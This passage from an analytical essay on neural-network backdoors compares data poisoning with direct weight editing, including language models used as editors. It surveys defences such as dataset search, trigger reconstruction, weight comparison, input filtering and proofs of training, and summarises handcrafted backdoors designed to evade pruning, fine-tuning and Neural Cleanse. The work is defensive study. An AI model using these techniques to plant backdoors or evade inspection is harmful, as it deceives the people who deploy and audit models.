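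MNIST was the exception. Clean training left almost a tenth of the weights untouched, probably because some pixels are dark in every image, so the weights attached to them have a gradient of zero. Poisoned fine-tuning changed 2,500 more weights than clean training did. The white patch may explain most of this difference, since Gu and colleagues had found that the lower right corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. If so, an inspector could use the extra changes to locate the trigger, which is more useful than knowing the total number of changed weights.

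Wang and colleagues also tried four other language models as editors. The number of weights changed was a poor predictor of the result. All five editors planted a working backdoor in the MNIST network, changing between 6 and 8,475 weights. On the news task, Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights without producing a working backdoor. On CIFAR-10, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights than any other successful editor but lowered clean accuracy to 69.47%.

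Wang and colleagues had no complete record of editing attempts, so their results show that direct editing can match poisoned training, but not how often it would. Equal success rates also do not prove that the two backdoors are identical. In the news test, the trigger always came at the end of the article, and the two versions might respond differently if the same word appeared in the middle.

### What finished weights show about their history

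In the least-squares example, w = 2 could come from honest data with a slope of 2, from the eight poisoned points, or from someone typing in a 2. The number alone is not enough to tell which. A network has far more weights, so it can hold more traces of how they were set, but most of those traces are ambiguous.

Counting changed weights, or using a scanner that compares weights, requires a reference model, a trusted earlier version of the model. Even with one, a dense change, in which small changes spread across a whole weight matrix, does not prove that the change came from training. In 17 of the 18 editing sessions that Liu and colleagues ran, the language model made a dense rank-one edit.

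A very sparse change is better evidence of editing, since ordinary training rarely leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged. But training with most of the model frozen also leaves most weights unchanged. A sparse edit may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues cite work by Takehi and colleagues, who repaired a fault in a language model by editing 0.016% of its weights. Fine-tuning an edited model afterwards hides the sparse pattern, because it changes nearly all the weights.

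Inspecting a finished model can sometimes rule out one way it could have been produced. Poisoned data alone cannot add a trigger detector to the architecture. In the example with a penalty on large weights, a weight of 11 shows that the supplier did not simply train the model to completion with the stated settings, because no dataset would produce a weight that large under them.

An inspector who holds the clean training points can also detect a mismatch. At w = 2, the gradient of the squared error on those points is not zero, so training on them alone did not produce the weight. The inspector cannot tell whether the supplier withheld some poisoned points or edited the weight after training. The check is weaker for deep networks, because developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

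Even if a poisoned dataset fully accounts for the weights, someone may have written them directly. Lu and colleagues start from finished weights and search for data that would produce them. In the least-squares example, a dishonest supplier could write w = 2 directly, work out the eight points afterwards and blame an outsider for them. Doing this for a deep network would be much harder, and the data might reproduce the weights only roughly.

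## Which defences each side of the division leaves available

The defences available to someone depend on what they hold and control. Li and colleagues show this for three scenarios, in which someone uses an outside dataset, an outside training platform or an outside model. In the table, "inference pipeline" means everything that happens to an input between its arrival and the model's answer, such as resizing or filtering.

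| Scenario | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| Third-party platform | Training set, training schedule | Model, inference pipeline |
| Third-party model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if its files are available |

Li and colleagues infer that defences designed for a later scenario also work in earlier ones, because defenders have less control in each successive scenario. This is true with respect to control, since someone who trains on a stranger's dataset ends up with a complete model and can do anything to it that a downloader could.

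But some defences need trusted data or a trusted model as well as control. A customer who supplied a platform with training data still has a clean copy and can use it to fine-tune the returned model, while a user whose only data came from a stranger may have no examples they can trust. Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known model can compare it with the original, but someone who trains from scratch has no earlier version. In both cases, a defence available in a later scenario is missing in an earlier one.

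### Searching the training data

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, is a method for finding poisoned examples. The trainer trains a network on the suspect data and then, for all the examples with one label:

1. records the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each example
2. subtracts the average list
3. finds the direction in which the lists vary most
4. scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction
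5. removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again

The "bird" class in the earlier example has 5,000 clean images and 500 with a yellow square. If the clean images lie at 0 along the chosen direction and the poisoned ones at 10, the average is 0.91, so a clean image scores 0.83 and a poisoned one 82.6.

The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority within their class. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 16 defences. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, backdoors still worked 41.4% of the time after this defence when the poisoning rate was 0.5%, and 95.3% of the time when it was 20%. Small classes probably explain much of this. Each class has only 500 training images, so if an attacker relabels a fifth of the dataset as one class, about 95% of that class is poisoned and the clean images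 become the outliers.

Like spectral signatures, activation clustering uses late-layer activations, but it splits those for each label into two groups and treats a small or clearly separate group as suspicious. Both methods need the dataset and a network trained on it, so classifying them by pipeline stage can mislead. Abad and colleagues list spectral signatures as an in-training defence. Wu and colleagues list it as post-training, but a buyer who has the model without the dataset could not run it.

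Certified partitioning limits the damage from poisoned examples without finding them. In a version that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many groups, the trainer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote. Each added example falls into one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 models answer "dog" and 200 answer "bird", moving 249 votes from "dog" to "bird" still leaves "dog" ahead by 451 to 449. Adding 249 examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the trigger is.

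However, each model trains on only a thousandth of the data. Li and colleagues note that defences with such guarantees usually perform worse in practice than those without. Training a thousand large language models this way would be impractical.

All three methods assume an honest trainer and a backdoor that came from stored examples. If an attacker edits the finished weights instead, the dataset contains no poisoned examples to find. An attacker who can edit all 1,000 voting models can also change every vote.

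### Watching the training run

A trainer can also look for poisoned examples by observing how training proceeds. Anti-backdoor learning, published in 2021, relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The trainer pauses early in training, sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest loss, and continues training on the rest. Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the set-aside examples, so that the network unlearns whatever they had in common.

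The assumption fails if the poisoned examples are hard to learn or if many clean ones are as easy to learn as the poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, average clean accuracy under this defence fell from 79.9% with no poisoned data to 17.9% at a poisoning rate of 20%. Like a search of the dataset, the method cannot help someone who receives a finished model. Guo and colleagues write that when the attacker trained the model, the defender "can only act at test time".

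### Examining the finished model

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model to a possible trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images of other classes into it. If m marks the pixels to replace and p holds their new values, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The search adjusts m and p to make the model output the class under test, and penalises the number of pixels in m. If most classes need a patch of about 60 pixels but "bird" needs only 12, the inspector suspects a backdoor that leads to "bird" and can treat the 12-pixel patch as a rough picture of its trigger.

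Neural Cleanse assumes that a small trigger works on nearly all images and leads to one class, but it assumes nothing about how the backdoor got there. It needs some clean images and a list of possible outputs short enough to try one by one. Language models have no such list because they can write almost anything.

Fine-pruning, from 2018, removes parts of the network instead of looking for a trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, deletes the filters that respond least, and fine-tunes what is left on clean data. The method relies on backdoors using parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle, which can be true of hand-made backdoors as well as trained ones. For example, the corner-pixel unit described earlier outputs zero on almost every ordinary photograph, so pruning idle units would delete it.

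Clean fine-tuning alone has no such target, and its success depends on how persistent the backdoor is, which varies widely. Clean data is also a serious requirement for language models. Chen and colleagues compare 14 earlier removal methods and find that ten require clean data from the model's intended task, while two others require knowledge of what kind of output the backdoor produces.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

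A defender who has a reference model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. Tanveer measures how much each row of each weight matrix has changed, then flags rows whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average. In one edited copy of Phi-2, the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average. Comparing the two models' answers to eight ordinary prompts would have missed this edit, because the copy's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested.

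The check assumes that a backdoor stands out from the other changes to the model. Chen and colleagues assume more specifically that different backdoors shift the weights in similar directions. They train pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract one model's weights from the other's to get examples of such shifts. To clean a suspect model, they shrink the changes that line up with these examples. This cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10% and reduced ordinary performance by less than 3%. An edit that moves the weights in a different direction could escape this method.

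The TrojAI programme tried both weight analysis and trigger reconstruction on a large scale. Its weight-analysis teams computed statistics from the weights of many models, such as averages and eigenvalues, and trained a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This worked better on models fine-tuned from a known source than on models trained from scratch, whose weights differ greatly anyway. Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction did better on models trained from scratch.

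So the choice between the two methods depends on how the model was trained apart from the attack, and neither "data poisoning" nor "direct model modification" describes that. This dependence also weakens the inference that Li and colleagues draw from their scenarios. Weight analysis suits someone who downloads a fine-tuned model, but it is much less effective for someone who trains from scratch, even though they have more control.

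Model size also affects how well each defence works. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, while trigger reconstruction was slower but did better as models grew. Reese and colleagues nevertheless consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs.

Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding it. TrojAI scored removal from language models by multiplying the share of the attack success rate that had been eliminated by the share of a general knowledge score that remained. A method that halves the attack success rate without lowering the knowledge score therefore scores 0.5. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. The worst entry reduced the models' average knowledge score to about 23%, no better than guessing on a four-option test.

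### Checking the architecture and the live inputs

A buyer can compare the model's architecture with its published design, if there is one. This check can reveal only changes to the structure, so it misses a backdoor in the weights, whether trained or edited.

Defences that check live inputs do not need the training data or the weights. STRIP, a 2019 method, blends each incoming image with many clean ones and runs the model on the results. Blends of an ordinary dog photograph tend to get varied labels. If the photograph contains a trigger, most of the blends still get the attacker's label, and the defender rejects the input. For text, a filter can remove words that look out of place, which catches rare strings but not triggers based on a topic or sentence structure.

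STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and works in any image, but it doesn't assume whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, an edit to the model or a compiler. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such defences slow the model down and raise false alarms, and that attackers can evade them with triggers computed separately for each input.

### Handcrafted backdoors against existing defences

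Researchers developed most of these defences using models with trained backdoors. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether the same defences would catch backdoors edited directly into a model. In small image classifiers, they found neurons that the network could do without, picked those that responded most differently to images with and without the trigger, strengthened that response, and connected it to a target class. They used 50 to 250 sample images and no training. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

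They also designed the edits with defences in mind. They kept the altered weights within each layer's normal range and avoided filters that pruning would delete. They set the altered neurons to stay at zero on ordinary images. The weights leading into those neurons then have zero gradients, so fine-tuning on clean data does not change them.

For comparison, they poisoned 5% to 20% of the training data for other copies of the networks. In the table, SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. The first seven rows show the attack success rate after a defence. The last three show how often a pattern reconstructed by the defender worked as a trigger, so a low figure means the defender recovered nothing useful.

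| Test | Network and images | Poisoned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Fully connected, MNIST | 99–100% | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Fully connected, SVHN | 91–99% | 95–100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Convolutional, SVHN | 97% | 97–98% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 82–96% | 88–95% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Face recognition | 94% | 98% |
| Fine-pruning | Convolutional, SVHN | 69–80% | 89–96% |
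| Fine-pruning | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 93–98% | 81–90% |
| Reconstructed patterns | Fully connected, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 44–97% | 13–19% |
| Reconstructed patterns | Convolutional, SVHN | 44–47% | 20–23% |
| Reconstructed patterns | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 14–18% | 15–16% |

Edited backdoors survived fine-tuning slightly better than those created by poisoning in most cases. Fine-pruning gave opposite results on the two datasets, so it does not show that edited backdoors are harder to prune. The two kinds of backdoor differed most clearly in the reconstructed patterns. Training on poisoned examples often made a network respond to patterns the attacker never chose, which gave the defender more to find. Edited networks did this much less, but on CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared in convolutional networks.

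Hong and colleagues also evaded Neural Cleanse on MNIST with a checkerboard trigger. When the trigger was larger than 12 × 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the edited models at most 10% of the time, and the attack success rate stayed above 98%. With an 8 × 8 trigger, they reduced detection to zero by letting the success rate fall to 93%. With a 4 × 4 trigger, evading detection reduced the success rate by 46%.

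These evasions are little evidence that editing itself helps an attacker avoid detection. Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers, and someone who poisons data can also choose a large one. Fine control over the success rate is more clearly an advantage of editing, since an outsider who poisons data cannot adjust the finished model, though a supplier who trains the backdoor could.

The whole comparison has a similar weakness, because the attacker who edited the models knew the defences and tested against some of them, while the poisoned models were made with the standard method. A malicious trainer can also prepare for defences, for example by adding a term to the loss, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did. The experiments therefore show that a defence that works on poisoned models can fail on edited ones, but they don't separate the effect of editing from the effect of the attacker's preparation.

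Hong and colleagues conclude more broadly that no defence can catch every backdoor, although some defence exists for any particular one. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program. Networks can compute almost any function, and verifying their properties is hard in the worst case. Their argument against a universal detector is persuasive, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs support it for certain classifiers. However, the argument applies equally to trained backdoors, and it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually insert are hard to find.

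### A newer test and a scanner for language models

More recently, Tanveer compared three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: one with edited weights, one with a backdoor from poisoned training, and one with harmless fine-tuning. The weight check flagged all three. The largest change was 20.4 standard deviations above average in the edited model, 14.6 in the poisoned one and 14.1 in the harmless one.

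A different defence distinguished the two backdoors. It prompts a model in various ways to see whether it leaks text memorised in training. The poisoned model's target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, and the edited model's in none. This makes sense, because the phrase appeared many times in the poisoned model's training examples. But this comparison used only one model of each kind, and another edited model, with changes to its word embeddings, behaved differently in the leak test. More models should be tested before the defence is used to tell edits from poisoning.

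Tanveer also reports results for Neural Sentinel, a scanner that can work without a reference model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and puts the most promising candidates into ordinary chat prompts. It then searches the outputs for requests to run programs, download files or take similar actions. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it finds such a request and "suspicious" if it finds weaker signs.

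| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the scanner found four of the five backdoors and raised no false alarms. If "suspicious" counts too, it flagged all five backdoored models and every clean one. It can therefore help an investigator who already has a reason to examine a model, but a company using it to approve safe models would have approved none. Tanveer refined the rules on these same models, so the detection rate may be lower on new ones. The scanner would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is a topic, or whose effect is biased advice instead of a request to run something.

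### How researchers test defences

The narrow range of tests in the literature makes it hard to say which defences work on edited models. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences work after training and about 33% during it. Over 73% of the papers test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence. All five attacks in the review's own experiments insert the backdoor through training, so the review, like the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does not test the defences on directly edited weights.

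Even against trained backdoors, results from small datasets often did not hold on larger ones. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, Metasift was the only tested defence that both stopped the backdoors and kept the model useful. It left attack success rates of at most 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced average clean accuracy to about 12%, even without an attack.

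Metasift was the only defence that worked at ImageNet scale in the study by Abad and colleagues. It selects a trustworthy part of the training data, so someone who had bought a classifier without its training data could not have used it. The study's results may be too pessimistic, since Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings.

They also found that defences that cope with difficult attacks do not always stop easy ones. After one clustering defence, a *BadNets* backdoor still worked 93.8% of the time. This result concerns the attack's difficulty, not the defender's access, but it is another reason to test a defence in each setting rather than assume it carries over.

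### Changes after inspection

Inspecting a model on delivery cannot reveal bits that someone flips later in memory, and Abbasi and colleagues describe recent attacks that need very few flips. ONEFLIP, an attack by Li and colleagues, inserts a backdoor by changing a single bit while the model runs. In an attack by Dong and colleagues that combines training with bit flips, a supplier trains a model that behaves normally but gains a backdoor when one bit is flipped. An inspector who searched the delivered model for a working trigger would find none, because the backdoor doesn't exist until someone flips that bit.

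A cryptographic hash can detect such a change, but only if it is computed from the weights in memory, because Rowhammer alters that copy and leaves the file on disk unchanged. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different string. The operator would have to hash the weights in memory repeatedly, and a flip between two checks could still do harm. Defences on live inputs keep working after a flip because they check the model's answers and do not rely on an earlier inspection.

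### Hashes, signatures and proofs of training

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one whose hash the user expected, but not that the file is safe. Tanveer points out that an attacker who supplies a malicious model can also supply its hash. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Together, hashes and signatures reveal when an intermediary has downloaded a clean model, edited it and passed it on as the original. They don't protect against a supplier who inserted the backdoor before signing, whether by training or by editing.

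A proof of training would establish more, by showing that running a stated program on stated data with a stated seed produced these weights. Hong and colleagues suggest that suppliers could attach a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation followed given rules. In 2021 they considered this too inefficient for neural networks, partly because training on ordinary hardware is not exactly repeatable. The methods by Choi and colleagues, described earlier, do not require exact repetition but catch only some forgeries.

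A supplier who edits the weights after training cannot give a sound proof that the stated program and data produced them. If the supplier instead trains on poisoned data, the proof can be valid, because it does not test whether the data is clean. The buyer could then search the disclosed dataset for poisoned examples, just as an honest trainer could. The proof would also have to cover how the supplier chose the seed, or tampering with the random numbers would go undetected.

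### Three firms and their defences

One firm might train an image classifier from scratch on photographs scraped from the web. Another might download a language model and fine-tune it on its own documents. A third might pay for access to a model through a web interface and never receive the model's files.

| Defence | Trains on scraped photographs | Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Buys access |
|---|---|---|---|
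| Searching the dataset | Yes | Only its own documents | No |
| Watching the training run | Yes | Only its own fine-tuning | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes | Yes, but weak for large language models | Only by sending many queries |
| Pruning and clean fine-tuning | If it has photographs it can trust | Yes, with trusted documents | No |
| Comparison with a reference model | No | If a trusted original exists | No |
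| Checking the architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hashes and signatures | For software and stored weights | For the download as well | No |
| Filtering live inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the firm with scraped photographs, the division between data and model leads to a sensible defence. The firm's main danger is that strangers have poisoned some of the photographs, and it can search them. Classifying attacks by who trained the model and what the victim received leads to the same defence, because the firm did the training and received data. The two approaches differ if someone has altered the loss calculation in a library that the firm uses. The division between data and model doesn't cover this attack. Under the other classification, the firm trained the model and received training code, so it should check the code.

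A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model can use the same defences whether the supplier poisoned the original training data or edited the weights, because in both cases it has the model but not the supplier's dataset. Its options therefore depend much more on what it received than on how the supplier inserted the backdoor. Because the firm also trains the model, it has to treat its own documents as a separate risk.

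The firm that buys access has the fewest defences. It can filter what it sends, check what comes back, and test the model with queries, but it cannot prune, compare or retrain. Li and colleagues note that users of an interface cannot modify the model. The firm has the same defences whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights. It can also ask the provider, who has the weights and perhaps the data, to run the others.

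In all three cases, who trained the model and what the victim received are at least as good a guide to the usable defences as the data-or-model division. Which defences are usable also depends on the trusted clean data and reference models that each firm already has. The division is more useful for judging how well a defence is likely to work. For example, a search of the photographs can detect only data poisoning, a leak test may work better on backdoors learned from repeated text, and a proof of training can expose an edit to the model but not a poisoned dataset.
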